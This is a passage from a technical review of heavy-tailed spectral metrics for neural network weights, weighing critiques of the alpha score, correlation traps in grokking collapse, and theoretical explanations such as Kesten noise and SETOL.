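Mason-Williams and colleagues treat a working network with a reset layer as a counterexample because the model performs well despite a bad metric value. In the theory, a high alpha marks a layer that has learned little, so it correctly describes a reset layer, which is untrained. But one layer's alpha is not enough to infer the accuracy of the whole network, because a network may not need every layer to be well trained.

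Their own numbers support using alpha as a sign that a layer has been trained. Across the 100 networks, the alphas of the trained middle layers averaged 4.1 to 4.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.4. Random matrices of the same size had a median alpha more than twice as high. But 17% of them also had alphas between 2 and 6, so a single alpha of 5 is weak evidence that a 512 by 512 layer has learned anything. The chance that all four middle layers of an untrained network would fall in that range is about 1 in 1,300. The overlap also depends on matrix size, since only 8% of random 768 by 768 matrices were in the range.

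Martin, like the critics, reasons from single layers to the whole network. He approximates a network's accuracy as the product of one quality factor per layer, each of which he says depends only on that layer's spectrum. By that formula, resetting layer 4 of an MNIST network to its initial weights would multiply the network's quality by 0.99, while giving the layer fresh random weights would multiply it by 0.10. Because the two replacements have the same kind of spectrum, no function of the spectrum can return both values.

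Martin could reply that the formula assumes a network close to its best trained state, and a network with a random layer isn't close to that state. The formula could then still be correct, but it would be useful only for networks already known to be well trained.

### Randomised layers in larger models

Mason-Williams and colleagues next repeated the replacement in ResNet34, ViT, GPT-2 and GPT2-Large, four of the public models whose tails they also tested. The starting weights of these models were not available, so they used only fresh random weights, with ten draws for every layer. For the language models, accuracy is the share of next words predicted correctly on a set of Wikipedia articles.

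| Model | Accuracy | Average alpha of trained layers | Average alpha of randomised layers, by layer type | Rank correlation of alpha with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 73.3% | 3.4 | 6.8 to 23.9 | 0.006 |
| ViT | 79.1% | 4.3 | 13.3 to 65.3 | −0.036 |
| GPT-2 | 39.1% | 3.9 | 11.7 to 18.2 | −0.038 |
| GPT2-Large | 43.9% | 4.0 | 12.3 to 26.0 | −0.134 |

The correlations in the last column are close to zero, and the paper concludes that alpha has no predictive power at this scale. But the calculation includes only randomised layers, which are all equally untrained, so differences in alpha cannot reflect differences in training. Alpha varies among these layers because of their shapes and because the fitting procedure chooses different cut-offs. Accuracy varies because the models depend on some layers more than others. There is no reason to expect the two to be related.

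The effect on accuracy varied widely by layer. Randomising an attention matrix in ViT left the model with 77% to 78% accuracy on average, while randomising its input or output layer reduced accuracy to chance. In ResNet34, randomising the first convolution in a block reduced accuracy to 2.5%, while randomising the second reduced it to 36%. Both models have shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, so randomising a layer may do little harm if its output is small compared with its input.

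The trained and randomised columns, by contrast, differ in every model. The clearest exception to the pattern is a set of small matrices in ResNet34 that adjust the size of the shortcut signal. After randomisation, 43% of these matrices still had an alpha between 2 and 6, although the model's accuracy fell to 16%.

An appendix tests whether an alpha between 2 and 6 predicts that a randomised layer will keep the model's accuracy within 10% of the original. The reported true and false positive rates match the paper's other figures only if prediction and outcome are swapped. On that reading, 8 of the 1,450 randomised matrices in GPT2-Large fell in the range, and 7 of those 8 kept accuracy within 10%, as did 97% of the matrices outside the range. In the MNIST networks, the shares were 44% inside the range and 39% outside it. Whether a layer's alpha was in the range therefore made little difference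 to the odds that the network still worked.

They could also test resets on Pythia-1B, a language model whose starting weights are public. Resetting an attention or feed-forward matrix to its starting weights lowered accuracy from 47.7% to between 33% and 43% on average, depending on the type of matrix, and fresh random weights gave almost the same results. None of the replaced layers had an alpha in the range. Accuracy was not clearly preserved, since it fell by 5 to 14 points, so this model is weaker evidence against alpha than the MNIST networks are.

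### Planting a spectrum before training

Mason-Williams and colleagues set the spectra of all layers at once, which addresses the possible objection that alpha is meaningful only as an average over a network's layers. Any weight matrix is a product UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold the singular vectors and Σ holds the singular values. They kept U and V random and changed Σ by dividing the singular values of a random starting matrix by the largest one and raising the results to some power. A power of 0 makes all the values equal, which sends alpha towards infinity, and a very high power shrinks all but the largest value towards zero. Ten starting spectra and 41 powers gave 410 networks.

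Before training, the networks with an average alpha between 2 and 6 classified digits no better than the others. An average alpha in this range therefore doesn't guarantee a good network, though few people would expect an untrained network to classify digits well whatever its spectrum.

Networks that started training with an alpha between 1 and 3 failed to learn, and their alphas stayed where they were. Those that started higher in the range learned the task and stayed in the range. Those that started above 6 also learned, and their alphas fell towards the range. But some of the accurate networks ended training with alphas outside it.

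An alpha near 2, the value Martin considers ideal, therefore coincided with failure when the researchers planted it. This does not contradict the idea that a learned tail is useful, because a tail planted with random singular vectors contains no information about the task. But imposing that alpha does not provide the benefit of a learned tail.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also found that a network's alphas before and after training were correlated. They conclude that well-trained networks have alphas between 2 and 6 partly because engineers start from similar random weights. They accept that training also lowers the alphas, which is close to what Martin and Mahoney mean by self-regularisation.

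### Training with the spectrum held fixed

In the most direct test, the researchers chose singular values with a given alpha for every layer, froze them, and trained only the singular vectors. They trained three groups of ten networks, with alphas of 2 to 6, 10 to 12, and 18 to 20. All three groups scored about 90% on MNIST (the third averaged 90.2%), and the researchers reported no statistically meaningful difference between them.

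The groups may have been much more alike than their alphas suggest, so the result may not settle the question. The frozen singular values came from random starting matrices whose alpha fell in the wanted range. Large random matrices of the same size have nearly the same spectrum, and their fitted alphas differ mainly because the fitting procedure picks a different cut-off each time. In the group with the lowest alphas, the layers had an average alpha of around 5, and none was close to 2. The experiment probably compared three sets of noise spectra, none with a real heavy tail.

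The networks also had a much higher error rate than the normally trained ones, about 10% against 3.2%. Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute this to a strong regularising effect of the frozen singular values. The size of those values may also have contributed, since their squares average one third in the square layers, and a layer cannot grow while its singular values are frozen.

Another experiment supports this explanation. It started with every singular value equal to 1, then trained only some of the three factors U, Σ and V for 30 epochs.

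| Factors trained | Test accuracy | Average alpha at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Σ only | 37.2% | 10 |
| U only | 93.2% | about 100,000 |
| V only | 94.9% | about 100,000 |
| U and V | 95.5% | about 100,000 |
| U and Σ | 96.5% | 26 |
| V and Σ | 97.4% | 33 |
| All three | 97.5% | 34 |

(The value of 100,000 has no meaning beyond the fact that equal eigenvalues have no tail to fit.)

With all singular values frozen at 1, the networks reached 95.5% accuracy, so training the singular vectors alone was enough to learn most of the task. Networks that trained only the singular values learned very little. This fits the earlier evidence that a tail helps only if its eigenvectors line up with what the task requires. Training the singular values along with the vectors reduced the error rate from 4.5% to 2.5%, so changing the spectrum was useful but not necessary.

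The last row is the paper's best counterexample to the range of 2 to 6 for alpha. By the usual rule, an alpha above 6 means underfitting, but these networks averaged 34 and were slightly more accurate than the 100 ordinary ones. None of their layers had its weights swapped or its spectrum frozen. Their alpha was probably higher because they started from equal singular values instead of ordinary random weights, so a fixed threshold for alpha may not apply to networks initialised differently.

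But in that same run, alpha fell from 249 after the first epoch to 34 at the end while accuracy rose from 90% to 97.5%, which is the direction of change the theory predicts. So the paper's claim that such metrics are "unrelated to performance or training" is too strong for its own data.

The experiments also don't test whether alpha ranks normally trained networks by accuracy, which is the test that matters most for Martin and Mahoney's original use of the score. The 100 MNIST networks all had the same design and training settings. The positive results from the 2020 prediction contest, where average alpha had the expected sign in all ten sub-groups, therefore still stand. Mason-Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they also did not examine audio models or every data-free metric.

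Neither Martin nor Mahoney appears to have published a reply by early December 2026. Martin's November paper came out before the critique.

### Methods that steer training or pruning by alpha

Several research groups have used alpha in their methods and report gains. If alpha were unrelated to training, these methods should help only by accident.

The learning rate plays a role similar to temperature in physics, and most training schedules lower it over time for the whole network. In *Temperature Balancing, Layer-wise Weight Analysis, and Neural Network Training*, Zhou, Pang and Liu (2023) instead give each layer its own rate. Their method, TempBalance, uses heavy-tail metrics to guide these rates, so that a layer that lags behind can take larger steps. They report that it significantly outperforms both ordinary training with random batches and carefully tuned spectral norm regularisation,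 which penalises large singular values.

The second baseline, spectral norm regularisation, makes this more than a comparison with a weak default, because it uses a scale metric and TempBalance uses a shape metric. But spectral norm regularisation also adds a penalty, whereas TempBalance changes the size of the steps. A gain over either baseline shows that adjusting the layers separately is worthwhile. Crediting alpha would require a comparison with an equally well-tuned version that gives the layers the same spread of learning rates by another rule, such as depth or chance.

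TempBalance also needs alpha only to identify layers that have learned less than the others. The gap between trained and random layers in the critics' data suggests that alpha can do this, at least roughly. Wilson and colleagues likewise describe this use of the metrics as finding "under-trained" layers.

*AlphaPruning* (2024) uses the heavy-tail theory to decide how much to remove from each layer of a large language model. Pruning requires more of alpha, which has to indicate which layers the network can spare. Inferring a layer's importance to the whole network from its alpha failed in the reset experiments.

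The MNIST networks provide a rough check. If layers with higher alphas were less important, resetting them should reduce accuracy the least. Among the first five layers, the pattern was nearly the reverse. Resetting layer 1, which had the highest alpha, lowered accuracy by 39.9 points. Resetting layer 2, which had the second-highest, lowered it by 6.3 points, and resetting each of the other three lowered it by less than two points. (The sixth layer has only ten eigenvalues, too few for a reliable alpha.) This is one small design, its first layer has a different shape from the others, and resetting a layer is not the same as pruning it. The result is still a reason to check the rule layer by layer in language models instead of inferring it from an overall gain.

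An overall gain is also easy to obtain in language models. GPT2-Large kept nearly all its accuracy in 97% of cases when one matrix became pure noise, so many ways of distributing mild pruning should work about equally well. A comparison can support alpha only if the pruning is heavy enough for the rules to give different results and the baselines include other ways of treating layers unequally.

The closest thing to a direct test in the theory's favour comes from *HTMuon* (2026), which modifies the optimiser Muon. Muon takes the matrix of recent updates and makes its singular values equal, so that the weights move equally far in every direction. *HTMuon* makes these updates heavy-tailed instead. One variant replaces the update's singular values with the sequence 1, 2^(−p), 3^(−p) and so on, where p is a fixed power. Setting p = 0 gives Muon. With p = 0.5 the eigenvalues of the update follow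 a power law with an exponent of 2, and with p = 0.25 the exponent is 3.

This variant produced lower alphas than Muon across the layers and outperformed it on LLaMA language models. The full version of *HTMuon*, which corrects the update's singular values without discarding them, did better still. Performance improved when researchers deliberately made the spectra heavier-tailed, the opposite of what happened when Mason-Williams and colleagues planted tails in MNIST networks. The two results are compatible because the optimiser builds the tail along directions that come from the data, while the planted tails had random directions.

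The heavier tail in the weights may not have caused the gain. A heavy-tailed update takes large steps where recent updates agree and small steps elsewhere, which could help by damping noise, with the lower alphas as a by-product. One could test this by comparing runs that reach the same alphas through different kinds of update.

Some of the people who developed these methods also worked on the theory. Martin is a co-author of the TempBalance paper, Mahoney is a co-author of *AlphaPruning*, and Tianyu Pang worked on both TempBalance and *HTMuon*. Mason-Williams and colleagues list further uses of the theory, including choosing where to attach adapters (small trainable additions to a finished model), setting the penalty on large weights and deciding when to stop training. Martin's November paper proposes another optimiser extension, WW-PGD, to apply his theory in training.

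Alpha may also be too coarse a target for such methods. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) deletes the upper tail of weight spectra to see what the models lose. It uses alpha only as a description and relies mainly on the inverse participation ratio, which measures how strongly a total is concentrated in a few components, because spectra with the same alpha can be concentrated to different degrees.

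For example, with a cut-off of 1, the toy tail of 1, 2, 4 and 8 has the same alpha, 1.96, as a tail of 1, 1, 1 and 64, because the two have the same geometric mean. The sum of the squares of each eigenvalue's share of the total, which would be 1 if a single eigenvalue held everything, is 0.38 for the first tail and 0.91 for the second. Optimising only for a low alpha could produce either tail.

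## When isolated eigenvalues point to overfitting

A lower alpha is not always better, even in Martin's own theory. His later work treats an alpha below 2 as a sign of overfitting, along with any isolated eigenvalue that remains after the layer's weights are randomly shuffled. Martin (2021) called such an eigenvalue a correlation trap in *How to Determine if Your Machine Learning Model is Overtrained* and took it as evidence that training had gone wrong. The slides of Calculation Consulting's *Heavy-Tailed Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) attribute traps to learning rates that are too large. The main evidence for both signs comes from experiments on grokking.

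### Grokking and the collapse after it

In grokking, a network reaches near-perfect training accuracy early, but its test accuracy stays low for a long time before rising sharply. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which a network can learn the relevant feature well before its test accuracy improves, because irrelevant contributions still cause errors. In this model, weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, changes the length of the delay, but grokking can occur without it.

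Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, continued training long after the rise in test accuracy. They trained a network with three weight matrices (784 by 200, 200 by 200 and 200 by 10) on only 1,000 MNIST images, 100 of each digit. They multiplied the starting weights by 8, which encourages grokking, and used no weight decay. Training ran for ten million updates with batches of 200, or two million passes through the training set.

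Test accuracy began to rise after about 100,000 updates and peaked at about one million. It then fell to around 50% while training accuracy stayed almost perfect. Prakash and Martin call this last stage anti-grokking. They later exaggerated by describing it as a return to chance, since guessing among ten digits gives 10%. With a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy fell slightly from its peak and then held steady.

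### Alpha in each stage

The table gives the average alphas for the run without weight decay.

| Layer | 100,000 updates (before the rise) | 1,000,000 updates (peak) | 10,000,000 updates (after the collapse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Second | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Average | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |

Alpha is high before the rise and very low after the collapse, so it separates two states that look the same from accuracy alone. In both, the network fits its training images but does badly on new ones.

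The exact values are less reliable. The standard formula for alpha always gives a result above 1, so the 0.9 cannot have come from it. Accuracy also peaked at an average alpha of 2.9, although the best value in Martin's theory is 2.

Prakash and Martin first claimed that alpha gives early warning of the collapse by falling below 2 before it happens. But by February 2026, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) reported that alpha crossed 2 just after the large drop in accuracy, and treated alpha as secondary to correlation traps as a signal. With weight decay, alpha levelled off near 2 during the long plateau in accuracy, as the theory predicts.

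Results on a second task contradict the rule. Prakash and Martin trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. Training accuracy was perfect in every stage.

| Stage | Test accuracy | Average alpha | Traps per matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 40% | 4.10 | 0 |
| Peak | 97% | 2.02 | 0 |
| After the collapse | 68% | 3.89 | 4.9 |

Here alpha rose when the network collapsed. At the peak, four of its eight matrices had an alpha below 2, and after the collapse none did. Anyone who treated an alpha below 2 as overfitting would have rejected the network at its peak and accepted it after the collapse. Prakash and Martin reply that this network overfits in every stage and that traps make the fits unreliable. It is hard to accept that a network overfits when it gets 97% of unseen sums right.

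Other work repeats the claim that alpha below 2 signals overfitting more often than it tests it. *SETOL* (2025), a theoretical paper by Martin and Christopher Hinrichs, says only that such layers may be slightly overfit. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* adopts the threshold in its background section, then tests whether an attacker can tell which records a network was trained on. Overall, the attacks succeeded more often against networks with a higher stable rank, whose spectra are closer to noise. The paper's abstract does not list alpha among the scores that tracked leakage.

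### Why some eigenvalues survive shuffling

To find correlation traps, WeightWatcher applies the shuffling control to a layer and counts the eigenvalues that still lie further above the fitted bulk edge than chance would explain.

The name "correlation trap" is misleading, because a trap is an isolated eigenvalue that remains after shuffling has destroyed the correlations between weights. A single huge entry is a rank-one matrix by itself, and moving it to another row and column doesn't change that matrix's rank or norm, so it produces the same eigenvalue wherever shuffling puts it.

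In a 1,000 by 500 matrix, the detection threshold of (NM)^(1/4) is 26.6 times the standard deviation of the other weights, so a single entry of about 27 standard deviations can in principle produce an isolated eigenvalue. The largest of 500,000 normally distributed values would usually be around 5 standard deviations. In practice, the entry has to be somewhat larger than the threshold. At 32 standard deviations, its eigenvalue is about 0.1 above the edge, or five times the typical random fluctuation.

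Prakash and Martin prove a stricter condition, which requires an entry of about 54 standard deviations here. They count only the squared entry divided by N and leave out the contribution from noise in the rest of the matrix.

The next table shows three signals, each with a norm of 35, added to noise of variance 1 in the same 1,000 by 500 matrix. The bulk edge is at 2.91.

| Signal | Largest eigenvalue before shuffling | After shuffling |
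|---|---|---|
| One entry of 35 | 3.13 | 3.13 |
| Every weight raised by about 0.05 | 3.13 | 3.13 |
| Weights raised by 0.05 in half the rows and lowered by 0.05 in the others | 3.13 | 2.92 (the new edge) |

The three signals cannot be distinguished from the spectrum before shuffling. Shuffling removes the third, which depends only on how the weights are arranged. The second comes from a nonzero average weight, which shuffling does not change, so it survives and can also produce a trap.

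In their February paper, Prakash and Martin wrote that traps shift the average weight by a large amount. A control in their later paper, *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026, last revised 1 December), makes it unlikely that this shift is the main cause of the traps. They counted an average of 38.2 traps in a collapsed MNIST network over 50 shuffles, and 36.4 after subtracting each layer's average weight.

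Very large entries explain the traps better, but not completely. The first layer of the collapsed network had an entry of −14.78. If most of its weights kept roughly their starting spread of 0.165, that entry is about 90 standard deviations in size, well above the threshold of about 20 for a 784 by 200 matrix. But when Prakash and Martin zeroed as many of the largest entries as there were traps, 22.8 traps remained. They conclude that a trap involves both large and smaller entries.

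A poorly fitting noise curve may also distort the count of isolated eigenvalues. The largest gap between the cumulative spectrum of the shuffled first layer and the Marchenko-Pastur law was about 1.2% before the collapse and 13.5% after it. The gap was still 7.6% once Prakash and Martin had removed the outliers and refitted the bulk. None of 1,000 simulated noise matrices had a gap that large. If the curve no longer fits the bulk, its edge is uncertain, and so is the number of eigenvalues above it.

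The published counts vary. The same paper gives averages of 7.5 and 1 traps for the first two layers at the end of training, which is inconsistent with a total of 38 because the third layer has only ten eigenvalues. At peak accuracy, the 2025 paper reports one trap per layer and the February one reports zero. A later robustness check found an average of 2.3 over the whole network at peak accuracy and 34 after the collapse. The increase is sharp in every case, but the counts do not consistently support the claim that healthy networks have no traps.

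### Measures that missed the collapse

Prakash and Martin compared alpha and the traps with four measures that other researchers had used to follow grokking:

- The weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights, rose throughout training without weight decay.
- Activation sparsity, the share of neurons that are nearly inactive, kept rising through both the improvement and the collapse.
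- Absolute weight entropy is computed from the sizes of the weights. A sharp fall is supposed to signal generalisation, but it also fell sharply during the collapse.
- Local circuit complexity, the change in the network's outputs when 10% of its weights become zero, stayed low.

The comparison is a little unfair to the weight norm. In a run with a different starting scale, the norm averaged 17.5 before the rise, 16.8 around the peak and 27.6 during the collapse. Someone watching only the norm would have noticed the change, although no fixed threshold separates good values from bad ones. Activation sparsity and circuit complexity need data, so they can't be used on a network that comes without any.

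### Whether traps cause the collapse

Traps and falling accuracy both appear late in training, but so would anything else that grows with time, so their timing is weak evidence of a link. Weight decay reduced the drop in accuracy and the number of traps, leaving two in the first layer and one in the second. But it also changes the rest of training, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the traps.

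Removing the traps is a better test. Prakash and Martin shuffled a layer's entries, recorded where each one went, deleted the outlying singular direction from the shuffled matrix, and put the entries back in their original positions. They took a collapsed MNIST network with 50.33% test accuracy and trained it for another 3,000 passes through the data in three ways.

| Treatment | Final test accuracy | Traps left |
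|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.75% | 37.8 |
| Changing the largest weights | 58.92% | 10.6 |
| Removing traps during training | 64.46% | 2.2 |

This is good evidence that whatever creates the traps causes some of the drop in test accuracy, though it does not account for the whole drop. In the run with a different starting scale, test accuracy averaged 89% around the peak. If the peak here was similar, removing nearly every trap recovered a little over a third of the lost accuracy. None of the three treatments deleted an equal number of ordinary singular directions for comparison, so part of the gain could come from disturbing a badly overfitted network and letting it retrain.

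When Prakash and Martin fed the collapsed network random noise with the same average brightness and variance as MNIST images, it almost always answered "5" with nearly constant confidence. Replacing a trap direction in the first layer with a random one greatly reduced the network's bias towards "5" on real digits. The layer's strongest direction had also come to look like a digit. The February paper interpreted this as memorisation of a particular training example, while the later paper treats the image as descriptive only.

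Not every trap is harmful. To find the ones that matter, Prakash and Martin remove each trap in turn and measure how far the network's output probabilities move on random inputs. The rank correlation between this score and the change in test error was 0.85 for the MNIST network, 0.90 for modular addition and 0.71 for a small language model. The score measures only how much a trap affects the outputs, so it can flag a possibly harmful trap without data, but determining whether removing the trap helps or hurts requires labelled test data.

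In their mathematical model, too, an isolated eigenvalue can accompany either higher or lower prediction error. The model is a linear regression with c times as many inputs as examples, in which the variance of the inputs along one direction is 1 + γ times that along the others. If c is 4, this direction produces an isolated eigenvalue when γ is above 2, and it increases the prediction error when γ is below 8, provided that the target depends on it. The eigenvalue is therefore visible in the spectrum at a γ of 5 and at a γ of 10, but the direction increases the error in the first case and reduces it in the second.

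### From small networks to language models

The MNIST network has about 200,000 weights, and its training was unusual in using very few images, inflated starting weights and millions of passes through the data. Prakash and Martin have since found the same sequence in an eight-layer GPT-2-style model. The model learned made-up facts and had to combine two of them to answer a question. Traps appeared around the time its test loss began to rise again. The evidence comes from three small settings, and Prakash and Martin do not claim that every kind of overfitting produces traps.

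They also ran WeightWatcher on OpenAI's open-weight language models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Both had many correlation traps and an unusual number of layers with an alpha below 2. The February paper suggested that these anomalies may hurt the models in unpredictable ways. Nobody has shown that they do, and the December version describes the finding as screening evidence only.

"Super weights", single weights on which a whole language model depends, are a reason for caution here. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that setting a few known super weights to zero in OLMo-1B, an open research model, made its perplexity 3,663 times worse. Doing the same in four other models also worsened perplexity by orders of magnitude. In five further models, zeroing weights chosen for their size alone had no measurable effect. A very large weight can therefore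 be essential or irrelevant to a model, and the spectrum of the shuffled matrix cannot show which.

A practical rule for a reader with a weight matrix but no data is to shuffle the matrix's entries before interpreting an isolated eigenvalue. An eigenvalue that disappears after shuffling reflects the arrangement of the weights, where a layer stores the patterns it has learned. If the eigenvalue remains, that is a reason to test the network on new data before trusting it, but not proof of overfitting.

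## Explanations of why heavy tails would go with better models

Heavy tails sometimes go with higher accuracy, but the experiments so far do not explain why. Theorists have offered four explanations, based on noise in the weight updates, the statistical mechanics of learning, Bayesian statistics, and networks simple enough to solve analytically. The explanations differ on which tail is best, and existing data count against parts of some of them.

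### Noise in the weight updates

Training on small random batches makes every update noisy, and some of that noise multiplies the weights. Consider a network with a single weight w, which predicts a number y from an input a as a × w. With one example per batch, learning rate η and half the squared error as the loss, each update replaces w with

(1 − ηa²) × w + ηay.

The factor in front of w changes from example to example. It is usually smaller than 1 in size, which keeps w in check, but a run of large inputs can multiply w several times over. In 1973 the mathematician Harry Kesten showed that repeated updates of this kind produce a power law. The probability that w exceeds t in size falls as t^(−μ), where μ is the positive number that solves

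average of |1 − ηa²|^μ = 1.

With larger batches, the batch average of a² replaces a². The table gives the learning rates at which μ reaches 4 and 2 for normally distributed inputs with variance 1. A smaller μ means a heavier tail.

| Batch size | Learning rate for μ = 4 | Learning rate for μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.33 | 1.67 |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches make the tail heavier, in line with the batch-size experiments. Hodgkinson and Mahoney (*Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*) and Gurbuzbalaban, Simsekli and Zhu (2021) used Kesten's mechanism to explain why training with random batches can produce heavy-tailed weights.

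The mechanism explains heavy tails but not accuracy, because the label y does not appear in the equation for μ. In this one-weight model, training on shuffled labels gives the same exponent as training on correct ones, although only the correct labels contain anything to learn. The power law also requires some error that training cannot remove. If one value of w fits every example exactly, each update only multiplies the distance from that value by 1 − ηa², so the distance shrinks to zero and no tail remains. Large image classifiers often come close to fitting every training example.

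Hodgkinson and colleagues describe the closest links between heavy tails and model quality. Heavy-tailed jumps can help training escape quickly from poor solutions. In earlier work, generalisation was also related to the distribution of very small gradients (the signals that set each update), whereas Kesten's mechanism explains the very large ones.

Another problem is that the explanation predicts heavy tails in the individual weights. According to *SETOL*, the 2025 paper by Martin and Hinrichs, the entries of trained matrices almost always fit a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially. A heavy-tailed spectrum caused by extreme entries would also survive shuffling those entries, but in a dense layer of VGG16 the heavy-tailed spectrum followed the Marchenko-Pastur law after shuffling. Heavy-tailed spectra have also appeared in full-batch training, which has no minibatch noise.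 A multiplicative process acting on the eigenvalues instead of the weights might avoid the problem with extreme entries, but Hodgkinson and colleagues call that an open question.

### The trace-log condition

*SETOL*, short for semi-empirical theory of learning, tries to derive alpha from the statistical mechanics of learning. In the classic version of that theory, a "teacher" network defines the correct outputs, and averaging over many possible "student" networks shows how well a typical student matches the teacher. Martin and Hinrichs use the trained layer T as the teacher. The students S are random matrices whose spectra have the same form as the teacher's. Their overlap with the teacher is R = (1/N) SᵀT, and the layer's squared quality is the sum of the squared entries of R, averaged over students. The product of the layer qualities approximates the network's accuracy.

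This calculation needs strong simplifications. It treats the layers as independent, drops the activation functions, and takes a high-temperature limit to make the averages easier to compute. It also assumes that everything that generalises lies in the directions of the largest eigenvalues.

A change of variables, from the student's weights to its matrix of correlations, then introduces an extra factor that depends on the determinant, the product of the eigenvalues. The factor drops out if that product is 1. This is the trace-log condition:

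Σ ln λᵢ = 0,

where the sum runs over the eigenvalues above a cut-off. For a spectrum with eigenvalues 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 at the top, the first four multiply to 64 and all seven multiply to 1, so the cut-off is at 0.125. If the power-law fit starts its tail at 1, the two cut-offs differ by 0.875.

Almost any spectrum has a cut-off of this kind. If the eigenvalues are scaled to average 1, the largest has a positive logarithm, while the logarithms of all of them add up to zero or less. As the cut-off moves down, the sum over the eigenvalues above it must therefore return to about zero somewhere, even in pure noise. The informative test is whether the trace-log cut-off falls where the power-law tail begins. Martin and Hinrichs conjecture that a layer is ideal when alpha is about 2, the eigenvalues in the fitted tail satisfy the trace-log condition, and the directions in the tail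 hold everything that generalises.

A layer can satisfy the trace-log condition without an alpha of 2. The formula for alpha makes 1/(α − 1) the average of ln(λ/λ_min) over the tail, so the logarithms of the tail eigenvalues add up to zero whenever λ_min, where the tail starts, equals e^(−1/(α−1)). This value is 0.37 for an alpha of 2 and 0.61 for an alpha of 3. The preference for 2 comes from observation, and the authors acknowledge that their theory does not require it for the best model quality.

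### From the theory to the two scores

The final formula gives a layer's squared quality as a sum over the tail eigenvalues, Σ G(λᵢ), where the function G depends on the form of the spectrum. Martin and Hinrichs insert several idealised spectra, one of which, with an alpha of 2, makes the squared quality roughly proportional to the largest eigenvalue. To relate quality to alpha, they assume, "for illustrative purposes", that the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue varies as 1/α. Smaller alphas mean higher quality here only because of that assumption.

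Another idealised spectrum gives a quality that grows with α × log λ_max, called weighted alpha, so a higher value means a better layer. This is the opposite of the rule in the 2019 and 2021 comparisons. The authors suggest that the older study scaled its matrices so that the largest eigenvalues were below 1 and their logarithms negative, though they say they have not checked this rigorously. That explanation does not fit the published scores, many of which were positive, because averaging negative numbers would give a negative score.

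### The three-layer test

Martin and Hinrichs tested the theory by training a network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons on MNIST digits. The network suits a theory about single layers because its first weight matrix holds 88% of the weights. They varied the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.32 and, in separate runs, the batch size from 32 down to 1, with five random starts for each setting.

As the learning rate rose to 0.16, the first layer's alpha fell towards 2 and the test error fell too. At 0.32, alpha dropped below 2, and both training and test error jumped. Reducing the batch size had the same effect, and the errors jumped at a batch size of 1. The trace-log cut-off and the start of the power-law tail moved closer together as alpha approached 2, and they crossed at the setting where the errors jumped. The second layer's alpha never reached 2.

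The agreement between the two cut-offs is the strongest result here, because they are calculated from the spectrum in different ways. The gap between them also tended to shrink as alpha approached 2 in the layers of VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and vision transformer models, and in the language models Falcon and Llama. But individual layers with an alpha near 2 could have a large gap, and this comparison did not include accuracy.

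The jump in error is weaker evidence that an alpha below 2 indicates overfitting. An overfitted network does well on its training data, but here the training error rose too, so the network had failed to train properly. The shuffling control also showed a correlation trap at that learning rate, which can distort the fitted alpha.

The third test was to delete everything below the cut-off in both hidden layers and measure the error again. With the trace-log cut-off, the test error hardly changed, which supports the idea that the top of the spectrum holds what generalises. But deletion had little effect throughout training, including the epochs when alpha was still well above 2, so passing this test does not identify an ideal layer. The trace-log cut-off also usually keeps more eigenvalues than the power-law cut-off, which makes the test easier to pass.

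The results that fit worst with a sharp boundary at 2 come from runs that trained only one layer and froze the others:

- When only the first layer trained, the test error fell almost in a straight line as alpha fell to 2. Below 2 it could keep falling, though more slowly, and the training error reached zero only at an alpha of about 1.7.
- When only the second layer trained, alpha fell to 1.5 and then rose again. The test error kept improving while alpha rose, and reached a minimum of just over 3%. After that the tail broke up, and different random starts gave different alphas.

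The authors suspect that with much longer training, alpha in the second case would return to 2. They also write that an ideal layer is not necessarily optimal for a finite training set. Since every real training set is finite, a layer that is not ideal but performs better would not contradict the theory.

They also computed the layer quality directly from the spectrum. The first layer's quality rose as the batches shrank, as expected, but it exceeded 100% with a batch size of 1, which is impossible for a share of accuracy. The second layer's quality varied so much between random starts that alpha was the more reliable measure.

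### Eigenvalues that repel each other less

Hodgkinson and colleagues set out to explain how a spectrum can have a heavy tail when the individual weights do not. Their explanation uses the repulsion between eigenvalues that also underlies the spacing test. For a random symmetric N by N matrix, the probability of a set of eigenvalues contains a factor |λᵢ − λⱼ| for every pair, which makes near-equal eigenvalues rare. They replace each factor with

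|λᵢ − λⱼ|^(κ/N),

so that κ sets the strength of the repulsion. With κ = N it has its usual strength, and with κ = 0 the eigenvalues are independent.

Structure in a matrix lowers κ, because it leaves the eigenvectors less freedom to point in random directions. Take a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix made of 1,000 by 1,000 blocks, each 10 by 10. Their formulas give these values:

| Structure of the matrix | κ |
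|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| Eigenvectors built from a small matrix and a large one (Kronecker-like) | 100 |
| Non-zero blocks only along the diagonal | 9 |
| Non-zero entries only along the diagonal | 0 |

The model treats training as a compromise between lowering the loss and staying close to the distribution of the starting weights. It describes the features, which are the last hidden layer's outputs on the training examples, and takes the final weight matrix to be the best linear fit from features to labels. As the matrix grows, its spectrum approaches the High-Temperature Marchenko-Pastur distribution, which depends on κ and on γ = 1/Q, the ratio of the matrix's sides. When κ is infinite, this is the ordinary Marchenko-Pastur law.

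For large eigenvalues, its density behaves like

λ^p × e^(−βλ), with p = κ/(2γ) + κ/2 − 1,

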